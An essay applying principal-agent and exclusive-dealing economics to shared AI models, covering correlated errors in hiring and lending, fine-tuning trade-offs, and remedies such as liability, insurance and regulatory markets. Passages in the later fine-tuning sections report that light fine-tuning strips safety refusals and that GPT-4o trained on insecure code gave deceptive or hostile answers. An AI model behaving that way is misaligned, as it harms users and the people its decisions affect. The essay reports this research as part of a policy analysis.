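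Much of the new agreement arose because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications, which was an improvement. But post-training also made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, an effect that appeared in eight of the ten. After post-training, the share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age. Bone and colleagues could examine intermediate versions from one developer, and they traced the age bias there to the stage in which the model learns from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in judging skills, so an employer that tested only for good hires would have seen the improvement and missed the bias.

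Similar mistakes also limit what a customer gains by consulting several models. If N estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, compared with about 1.08 for thirty from a single model.

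The correlation between leading models depends on the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, while the weaker models had correlations of about 0.9 with one another. A customer who wants a second opinion would do better to compare models' mistakes on its own work than to rely on the models coming from different developers.

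Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs implied about 2.3%. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or by sending each problem to the most suitable model, therefore could not have scored above 94.8%. However, 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

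### Shared faults and hard questions

Models can fail on the same question because it is hard, even if they have no fault in common. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent and all questions are equally hard, both fail on 4% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each answers 60% of the rest correctly, with independent errors, both fail on 8% of all questions. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect 4% and conclude that the models fail together twice as often as they should.

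Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, corrected for question difficulty in the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used. Much of the similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs it reversed. But this correction can also hide real similarity. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no similarity, because any question that all of those models missed counted as hard. The similarity emerged only as they added other developers' models. In the larger and more varied of the two datasets, some similarity survived the correction, and models seemed to cluster by developer.

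*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also accounts for tempting wrong answers. It uses other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, and counts only the agreement beyond that. The measure has the same difficulty if the other models share the fault.

When every model misreads an applicant's file, the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a fault from their training data, a differently trained model might read the file correctly. If the file itself is confusing, another model probably won't help, and the applicant needs a person to review it or a chance to supply more information.

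Whether models that make the same errors count as different agents therefore depends on the question. Their developers are separate agents in common agency theory's sense, since each makes its own choices and earns its own revenue, and a bank can move its spending from one to another. This gives the bank some bargaining power and a backup supplier. But if both models make the same error about a loan applicant, having two developers doesn't help that applicant.

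The theory may also explain why separate developers would leave similar gaps. If they compete for the same customers, they face roughly the same rewards, so they have reason to neglect the same attributes even if they share no data or staff. Shared rankings strengthen this effect by giving developers the same target. Competition makes developers work harder on what customers reward, but doesn't give any of them a reason to work on care for outsiders. Either shared rewards or overlapping training data could have produced the age bias that appeared in eight developers' models, and none of the studies above separates the two causes.

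A developer could in principle sell different versions of a model that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which studies the limits of training such models, cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. The obstacle to selling them may be partly commercial, since no employer would pay extra for a version just because it rejected different people than the versions its competitors used.

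### Why a single shared model can be better

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the danger of exclusion is overstated. If ten firms have ten jobs to fill, ten people get jobs however the firms rank them. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. Using different models changes who is left without a job, but not how many people are.

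The hiring simulations give some support to this view. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more if all the firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely if the firms chose at random.

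But the argument assumes a fixed number of places, which suits jobs better than loans. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to repay, so if all banks use a model that underestimates how likely people with irregular incomes are to repay, they may make fewer loans. The same is true of a ministry that uses a model to decide who qualifies for a benefit. Even for jobs, the argument only addresses how many people are left out, not the harm to a person who is left out because of an error.

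Hedden and Raghavan's point about correcting mistakes seems stronger. When one model makes all the decisions, its effects are easier to trace, an auditor has only one system to examine, and a fix by the developer reaches every customer. With ten separate models, the auditor may have to find ten different faults and persuade ten developers to fix them.

However, someone first has to notice the fault. An applicant whom one bank refuses and another accepts has reason to suspect that the first bank made a mistake. If ten banks use the same model and all refuse, the refusals look like confirmation that the applicant is a bad risk. A shared model makes a known fault easier to repair, but it removes one way for outsiders to discover faults. It also lets each customer wait for another to pay for an audit.

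Hedden and Raghavan suggest a compromise in which everyone shares a single system that combines the scores of many different models. It could be at least as accurate as the separate models, and an auditor would still have only one system to check. However, Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether it is practical. It would also help only to the extent that the models' errors differed. For example, adding a tenth model that underestimates the same applicants as the first nine would not help those applicants.

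### Competition among models with different biases

Models may differ in their aims as well as their mistakes, because their developers want different things. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows when a user who consults several biased models can do nearly as well as with one that fully shares the user's aims.

In their example, a doctor gets advice from models backed by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so averaging the companies' aims cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's own aim. The general condition is that some weighted average of the developers' aims, plus a constant, matches the user's aim to within a small error ε for every action the user might take and in all circumstances.

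Collina and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium among the developers, the user then does at least as well as with a fully aligned model, minus 2ε. They assume that the user can consult all the models and knows how each behaves, and that a single honest model could tell the user the best action. Under these assumptions, if one developer switched to honest advice, the doctor would make the same decisions regardless of which developer it was. In equilibrium, no developer gains from switching, so the weighted average of their gains cannot be positive. That average is within 2ε of the doctor's gain, so honest advice could improve the doctor's results by at most 2ε. A similar result holds for a user who tests all the models and picks one, which is closer to how a bank buys.

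The guarantee weakens if every developer neglects the same thing. Suppose treatment X has a short-term benefit of 0.6 but causes long-term harm of 0.3, while treatment Y has a benefit of 0.5 and causes no harm. The doctor prefers Y, which is worth 0.5 overall, to X, which is worth 0.3. If all the developers care only about the short-term benefit, they all prefer X, and any weighted average of their preferences also favors X. No developer then has a reason to tell the doctor about the long-term harm. The error ε is at least 0.1, so the theorem guarantees the doctor no more than 0.3, which is what X provides.

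Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for what the user wants but miss in random directions. With enough models, the misses average out, provided they are largely independent. If they were as correlated as the errors in the numerical estimates above, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

They tested the condition with answers to opinion surveys and found that a mixture of models' opinions could match a person's better than any single model did. The best-fitting mixture can never do worse than the best single model, since that model alone counts as a mixture, so only the size of the improvement is informative, and they report that it was substantial. This is encouraging for users whose views lie between those of existing models, but a view that no model represents may still be out of reach.

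The theorem also leaves out two of the gaps that matter most for a shared model. It compares the user's result with what the user would get from an aligned model that has the same information as the others. If no model can recognise an unusual loan file, an aligned one with the same information couldn't either, so the bank would do badly and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also considers only the user's aims, and here the user is the bank. Competition among developers might give the bank the advice it wants, but the applicants would benefit only as far as the bank cared about them.

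## Fine-tuning and private models as a move to exclusive agency

A bank that shares an AI model with thousands of other customers can try to get its own, either by training a copy of an existing model on its loan files or by building a new one. Either step moves the bank towards exclusive agency, in which the agent answers to the bank alone. The bank no longer has to compromise with the ministry, but it loses some of what other customers' money was paying for.

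### When an agent serves only one principal

*Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) sets out when exclusivity is better for the parties than common agency. In the model, two manufacturers are the principals and a shop is their agent. Each manufacturer names the profit it requires if the shop sells only its product and the profit it requires if the shop sells both. The shop then chooses the arrangement that leaves it with the most profit.

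Suppose a bank and a ministry bid in this way for a small AI developer. Working for the bank alone would create a joint gain of 10, and working for the ministry alone, 8. Serving both would create 14 if the two coordinated their rewards, but 12 if they set them separately. They set them separately, and the developer serves both. As in a menu auction, each principal keeps what it adds to the total of 12, which is 4 for the bank and 2 for the ministry, and the developer gets the other 6.

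Now suppose their separate rewards conflict more, which reduces the gain from sharing to 9. The developer works for the bank alone, since 10 is more than 9. The bank has to match the 8 that the ministry would offer, so it keeps 2. The ministry gets nothing, although the three of them could have shared 14.

The parties therefore choose the arrangement with the larger joint gain, net of what they lose by setting rewards separately. Without these losses, a second principal would only add opportunities, and nobody would need a contract that forbids the agent to serve others.

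The losses depend on how the principals' interests interact. In one version of the model, the shop dislikes risk and the manufacturers cannot verify the prices it charges. If the two products are perfect substitutes with the same costs, the second adds no variety and the shop always deals with one manufacturer. If demand for each product is unrelated to demand for the other, the contracts don't interfere and the shop sells both. By this reasoning, the bank and the ministry have little reason to seek exclusivity, because the bank's summaries don't interfere with the ministry's letters. Two banks competing for the same engineers' time have more reason to seek it.

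Martimort (1996), in *Exclusive Dealing, Common Agency, and Multiprincipals Incentive Theory*, studied whether manufacturers prefer exclusive retailers or a shared one when retailers have private information and wholesale contracts are secret. They may prefer either, depending on how serious the information problem is and whether their brands are substitutes or complements. A simple case suggests why both factors matter. Suppose each manufacturer supplies less than it otherwise would, to limit what a shop earns from knowing demand better than the manufacturer does. If the products are complements, like printers and ink, each cut also reduces sales of the other product, and manufacturers who ignore this cut too much. If they are substitutes, a shared shop can replace one product with the other, so cutting supply is less effective and the shop keeps more of the profit.

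### When exclusivity harms others

In 1922 an American court struck down a contract that stopped a Boston shop from selling rival dress patterns. The legal scholar Robert Bork later objected that a manufacturer has to compensate the shop for giving up other products, and so would not buy exclusivity just to shut out a rival. Bernheim and Whinston found that Bork was right about a single market with flexible contracts, but that a second market can change the result.

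Suppose manufacturers A and B can sell through one shop in each of two towns. In each town, either product alone yields a profit of 10, and the two together yield 14. B must invest 6 before it can produce anything, and the first shop signs its contracts before the second opens. If B loses the first shop, it will not invest, because it adds only 4 to the profit in the second town, less than the 6 it must invest.

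| | A has an exclusive deal with the first shop | Both products in both towns |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of A, B and the first shop | 20 | 16 |
| Profit of the second shop | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 22 |

A and the first shop gain enough from exclusivity to agree on it, at the expense of the second shop, which had no part in the deal. Calzolari, Denicolò and Zanchettin (2019) show in *The demand-boost theory of exclusive dealing* that exclusivity can be both profitable and anticompetitive even without a second market, if prices exceed the cost of an extra unit and the dominant firm has a strong advantage over its rivals.

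A large software company might do similar harm by paying an AI developer to refuse to serve a smaller rival that needs access to several developers' models to cover its costs. Banning exclusive contracts might not help. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, A may respond by getting the first shop to buy so much that B still can't sell there profitably.

A bank that trains its own copy of a model does not shut out other customers, because the developer can still serve them.

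### From prompts to private models

Customers can adapt a model in several ways, which give them different amounts of control over the agent. A model's *weights* are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and an *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download.

| Option | What the customer controls | What stays as the developer set it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model's standing instructions | The weights, the ranking of instructions, and when the model changes or retires |
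| Retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt | The facts available to the model | The same, including how well the model uses those facts |
| Fine-tuning through a developer's service | The examples or scores for a last stage of training | The original model, the available training methods and the hosting |
| Fine-tuning open weights | The weights, all further training, the hosting and the timing of updates | Whatever the model learned before release, unless later training changes it |
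| Training a new model | The data, methods and rewards | Nothing, apart from what it learns from other models' outputs |

With prompts and retrieval, the bank is one of several parties instructing a model whose training reflects many customers' rewards. Fine-tuning makes the bank the main principal for one stage of training, with the model as the agent. The developer is still a common agent, and it made most of its choices before it received the bank's data. Only a private model trained from scratch, such as the national models that some governments fund, gives the customer control from the beginning.

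Open weights give customers security that a service can't. As The Decoder notes, users can run an open model privately and rely on a version that its provider can't alter or shut down. But a bank that downloads a model for free gives its developer no reward, so it controls its own copy but has almost no influence over the next one. The bank may also still share a base model with other customers. The newsletter Interconnects describes the use of open models as highly concentrated, so many private models probably start from the same few originals.

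### Who pays to adapt a general model

Some firms adapt a general model and sell the result. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the bargain between such a firm, called the specialist, and the general model's developer. They first agree on δ, the developer's share of revenue. The developer then brings the model to a performance level α₀, and the specialist raises it to α₁. In the paper's illustration, δ is 80%, α₀ is 21 and α₁ is 25. If revenue equals final performance, the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

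Suppose the developer's cost is c₀α₀² and the specialist's is c₁(α₁ − α₀)². Each invests until one more unit of performance would cost as much as its own share of the extra revenue:

α₀ = δ/(2c₀)

α₁ − α₀ = (1 − δ)/(2c₁)

With c₀ = 0.01 and c₁ = 0.005, the specialist can improve the model more cheaply than the developer can. If the developer keeps all the revenue, the specialist adds nothing, performance is 50 and the developer earns 25 after costs. If the developer keeps two thirds, performance is about 67, the developer earns 33 and the specialist earns 17. Even a developer that could dictate the terms would therefore give up a third of the revenue. The developer would keep all of it if the specialist's costs were at least as high as its own.

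When there are many specialists, Laufer and colleagues classify each as a contributor, a free-rider or an abstainer. Suppose a general model performs at 50, revenue is 1 per unit of performance, and a specialist keeps 40% of the revenue. The specialist receives 20 without improving the model, and another 0.4 for each unit of performance it adds.

| Cost of using the model unchanged | Cost of the first unit of improvement | What the specialist does |
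|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | Improves the model and sells it |
| 10 | 0.6 | Sells it unchanged |
| 30 | 0.6 | Stays out |
| 30 | 0.2 | Improves it if enough cheap improvement is possible, and otherwise stays out |

These answers assume that the specialist's profit has only one peak as it invests more. "Free-rider" is a little harsh for the second case, since that specialist still pays the developer its share.

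Free-riding in the usual sense occurs when specialists bargain over the developer's share of revenue. Suppose ten specialists sell a model unchanged and each gives the developer half of its revenue. With c₀ = 0.05, the developer raises the model's performance to 50. If one specialist negotiates the developer's share of its revenue down to 40%, the developer has less reason to invest, and performance falls to 49 for all ten. That specialist then keeps 29.4 in revenue instead of 25, while the other nine together lose 4.5.

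The game has only one attribute, performance, so it can't show effects on any other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds safety and finds that a weak minimum standard applied only to specialists can make the final products less safe. This happened to two of the three products in its example. One plausible reason is that the developer leaves the specialists some safety work that it would otherwise have done.

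### Attributes the customer did not ask about

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the bank's case, in which a credit-risk assistant was fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decision-quality score rose from 0.34 to 0.52. On general safety tests it refused 87.5% of harmful requests, down from 91.5%, which a bank might find acceptable. But on prompts that tested fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%, and refusals fell from 8% to zero.

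The fair-lending percentages are all consistent with a test of just 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none. The original model was also poor at judging fairness. Even so, the bank's own measure improved while the treatment of applicants got worse, and the general tests showed little sign of this. Seth and colleagues then repaired the model, which brought refusals back to 8% and raised the quality score to 0.62, but biased justifications fell only to 83%, still higher than before the bank's training.

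They also fine-tuned four small models on harmless data from up to five fields, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than the originals. Training on mathematics reduced refusals by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions reduced them by 26 to 44 points. Training on code made almost no difference to one model's refusals but reduced another's by 64.5 points. The subject of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much refusals will fall, so a customer has to test its own copy.

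A little fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with as many as 85.7%. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Choosing examples that conflicted least with the safety training did not prevent the rise in compliance. The models still seemed to recognise harmful requests, and a few safety examples restored most refusals, so the problem takes little training to fix if somebody notices it.

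Medical models show a similar but less uniform pattern. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that fine-tuning for medicine lowered one model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and another's from 6.40 to 4.85. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases, and the original did so in 6. That difference alone could be due to chance, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no overall safety benefit from medical training. One medical model was safer than its original and several were less safe, which suggests designers can preserve safety if they plan for it.

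### Protecting an attribute by naming it

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, developed a way to plan for it. The customer supplies examples of the task it wants to improve and a reference set of prompts on which the model's answers should stay the same. The method looks for a small change in the weights, Δ, that maximises

g·Δ, subject to ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ

Here g is the direction that improves task performance fastest, F measures how much each change in the weights alters the reference answers, and ρ is the most those answers can change before the customer objects. The method then selects the training examples that come closest to producing this change in the weights.

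In a test on medical exam questions, the best ordinary selection method raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points but lowered the model's truthfulness score by 8.3. With the protective limit in place, accuracy rose by 1.5 points, less than half as much, and truthfulness fell by 3.8. But when the team trained a model for emotional support, its scores in mathematics and general knowledge also rose, by 8.4 and 4.4 points, so there was no trade-off.

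The difference resembles the one between substitutes and complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. In the medical case, 77% of the candidate training examples helped the task partly through changes that also affected the reference answers, compared with only 8% in the emotional-support case. This measurement is useful because economists usually have to assume whether two tasks interfere.

The limit protects only what the reference set covers, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Its protection sometimes extends further. In one test, a fairness score stayed above its original level even though the reference set didn't cover fairness. A bank can't count on that, so someone has to think of loan applicants before training starts.

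### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the best-known case, GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave deceptive or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from lost refusals, where a model complies with harmful requests it would previously have refused. Some researchers think emergent misalignment occurs because the training strengthens a bad "persona" already latent in the model, while others attribute it to the intentions the data imply or to the training process itself.

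Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. Stopping training before that point avoided the effect and kept an average of 93% of the task performance. Few businesses would deliberately train a model on insecure code, so the result is better evidence about the danger of bad data than about ordinary customisation.

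Fine-tuning open weights also gives more practical control to the customer, who can save the model at intervals and go back to an earlier version. Schreiber and Goldstein could not do this with GPT-4o, so they slowed its learning instead, which removed about three quarters of the effect. Either remedy requires the customer to test for bad behaviour outside its own task.

### Whose attributes customisation restores

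Fine-tuning can restore an attribute that the customer values and can measure. If the bank wants its model to flag unusual loan files, it can collect examples, train the model on them and check the results. The developer had little reason to do this for one customer.

Fine-tuning mostly adds the customer's own measure to what the model had already learned. It can also weaken attributes that other principals paid for. A hospital's privacy tests gave the developer a reason to build privacy into the shared model, but a bank's fine-tuning of its own copy doesn't reward preserving privacy. The developer's published safety test results also no longer apply to the bank's copy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and testing to get a reliable estimate of safety, which adds to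 the cost.

Exclusive agency removes the conflict between the bank and the ministry but gives applicants no say. If the bank's past decisions were unfair, applicants may be worse off than under common agency, because the bank now rewards the model for repeating those decisions.

### The price of independence

A customer that wants full control of its copy must accept older capabilities or pay for a new model itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In September, the gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. From January to May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across a broad index of abilities, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

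*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public tests may understate the gap, however. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

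Suppose the best closed model is worth 100 to the bank, and that this value has been growing by 2 a month. An open model six months behind is worth 88. The bank gains from adapting the open model only if the value this adds, plus any savings on fees, minus the cost of adaptation, exceeds 12. The bank would also have to repeat some of the work whenever it moved to a newer model. Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's service may reduce the six-month lag, but the bank then depends on the developer to keep that model available.

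The gap in safety seems larger than the gap in capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the dangerous cybersecurity and biology tasks in one evaluation. A bank that starts from such a model has to supply the protections that a closed developer would have provided, and it has little business reason to do so.

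There seems to be no recent public count of how many firms fine-tune their models. Menlo Ventures' estimate of how much enterprises use open-source models is the closest substitute, but it includes firms that run an open model unchanged and leaves out those that fine-tune a closed one.

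## Creating a payer for attributes that no customer rewards

A bank that trains its own copy of a model gets more of what it wants, but loan applicants still have nothing to offer the bank or the developer. Someone else could pay for careful handling of their records. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston proposed two ways of adding a party to the arrangement to help the principals. A payer for outsiders such as the applicants would face many of the same difficulties as that added party.

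### Two remedies in the original theory

One remedy is a *principals' principal*, a risk-neutral party that pays the principals according to the outcome. It promises each principal what the outcome is worth to the others, minus the others' share of the agent's reward. In the earlier case of five principals, each compared its own gain of 20 from extra effort with the full 40 added to the agent's pay. If each is also promised the 80 that the other four would gain, it compares 100 with 40 and wants the extra effort.

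Under Bernheim and Whinston's formula, the principals' principal pays the J principals a total of J − 1 times their joint net gain and recovers the money through fixed fees. The total is four times the gain with five principals and 999 times with a thousand. The principals' principal must also have no dealings with the agent, because with five principals it owes them 4 for every extra 1 they gain together, and so could save money by paying the agent to work less.

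The other remedy is a risk-neutral intermediary, which takes offers from the principals and makes a single offer to the agent. Several principals can get efficient results from a risk-neutral agent, and the intermediary fills that role by bearing the risk and looking for the cheapest way to get the work done. A central purchasing office could do this for all the AI that ministries buy, as long as no ministry could also pay the developer directly. Otherwise, a ministry might insure the developer against bad results, as the ministry did in Dixit's model, and weaken the incentive again. Bernheim and Whinston note that payments among principals have no effect on the outcome when all of them can deal with the agent, because each principal can undo the payments in its own offer.

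Both remedies serve the principals' joint interest, which does not include the interests of outsiders. In the earlier example with three attributes, principals who acted as one reduced care with outsiders' records by 0.50, more than separate principals did. Better coordination therefore helps outsiders only if someone represents them. Suppose a public agency can measure care as precisely as customers measure accuracy, and it adds a bonus of 1/3 for care while the united customers keep theirs at 1/2. Care then returns to its original level, and accuracy and speed each rise by 0.33 instead of 0.50. The agency, the customers and the developer together lose about 0.31, and outsiders gain 0.50.

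### Liability

Liability makes a firm pay the people it harms. The performance measure is the harm those people can prove in court, so nobody has to list the neglected attributes in advance.

The difficulty is that victims must prove the harm. In the earlier example of an AI agent working on a platform, the parties invested 3 in safety if they bore all of the harm and 1 if they bore a quarter of it. If victims can prove only one harm in four, the parties bear only a quarter of the total harm even when they fully compensate the proven cases, so they invest 1. To get an investment of 3, courts would have to award four times the harm in each proven case.

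Liability is also weak against disasters, because a firm can't lose more than it has. If a failure has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, but a firm worth $2 billion stands to lose only $20 million on average.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but it leaves discrimination and purely financial loss to other laws, so it does not help someone whose loan application a model wrongly rejects.

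### Insurance

An insurer that covers a firm's liability can base the premium on the claims it expects, so a careless firm pays more and care is rewarded before anyone gets hurt. Insurance can't add this reward where the law makes nobody liable, because there are no claims to insure. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, insurance may even weaken the incentive that liability created.

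Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits a bank worried about its chatbot getting worse, but does little for people harmed by an error the model made from the start. Other insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked US regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

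### Conditions on public contracts

A government can refuse to buy a model unless the model protects people who are not customers. Taxpayers then pay for that protection through the contract price, and the contract specifies how to measure it. Because many customers share the model, one buyer's condition can also benefit people affected by the other customers' use of it.

Suppose a ministry makes its contract conditional on a fix that costs the developer 10. If the contract would earn the developer 12 before that cost, the developer makes the fix and may well supply it to everyone. If the contract would earn only 8, the developer gives up the contract, and the condition achieves nothing. The developer can also build a special version for the ministry, in which case the fix doesn't protect outsiders affected by other users.

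Public buyers don't always represent outsiders. The federal "neutrality" terms concern a model's political slant, and the Pentagon used its buying power to try to remove Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance.

### Minimum standards

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, and developers of the most capable ones to also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

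California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, according to the AI news site TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer therefore writes much of the standard the state holds it to, and can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

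OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Wrongly refused loans would not meet this definition, however many there were.

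A standard can also fail by applying to the wrong firm. In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a weak safety minimum that applies only to specialists can make products less safe. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases, assuming that the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

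| Legal minimum for safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, each firm adds 0.25. If the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist would rather do all the work than leave the market. The specialist then does just enough to comply, and safety falls slightly. The paper proves that some weak minimum for the specialist lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

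Suitable legal minimums for both firms raise safety and increase both firms' profits. Each firm would invest more if it could count on the other to do the same, but neither can rely on the other's promise. The law makes that promise believable, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

This model assumes that customers pay for safety. If they pay nothing for an attribute, both firms leave it at zero, and a weak minimum standard can't lower it further. A weak standard is therefore more of a danger to attributes that customers pay too little for, such as reliability, than to care for outsiders.

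### Who pays the auditor

Standards depend on reliable inspection, but companies often choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose the client if they report bad news. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

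The study changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. But it suggests that a developer could pay for an audit without controlling the auditor, for example by contributing to a fund that a regulator manages.

### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that private companies do much of the regulating. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

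One of their examples is the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed company to attack their models and look for weaknesses. A group of government experts would judge whether that company's methods gave high confidence that the models were safe. The aim is to attract private investment in better testing methods while elected governments set the goals.

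The private regulator would itself be a common agent, because the AI developer would pay its fees and the government would control its licence. Suppose the licence is worth 50 to a regulator, and it earns 10 from a developer that would leave if the tests were strict. The regulator gains by being lenient if the chance of losing the licence for it is below 20%. Competition among regulators makes this worse if the government can't check the results, because developers will choose the most lenient regulator.

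Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger and give two examples of poor oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX and had too little money to supervise the company. Hadfield and Clark think a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies.

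That advantage shrinks when there are few companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark say two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators, and three developers already receive nearly all enterprise spending on model APIs. The proposal looks more promising for the many firms that use AI in hiring or lending. Smaller countries could save money by licensing regulators that larger countries had already examined. But countries could also free-ride, like Gailmard's committees, by each waiting for another to examine the regulators.

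### Paying for a result in advance

A *purchase commitment* is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard once someone supplies it. The best-known case concerns vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011) explain in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* that companies were unlikely to earn an attractive return on new vaccines for the developing world. Like loan applicants, the children who needed the vaccine valued something they could not pay for.

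GHTC's *Exploring the role of the US Government* lists the donors as Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation, which together committed $1.5 billion. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly the first 64 million doses. In return, it agreed to a base price of no more than $3.50 per dose for all 300 million.

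*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. By that estimate, the fund comes to about $2,100 per life saved, not counting the base price, which donors and governments also had to pay.

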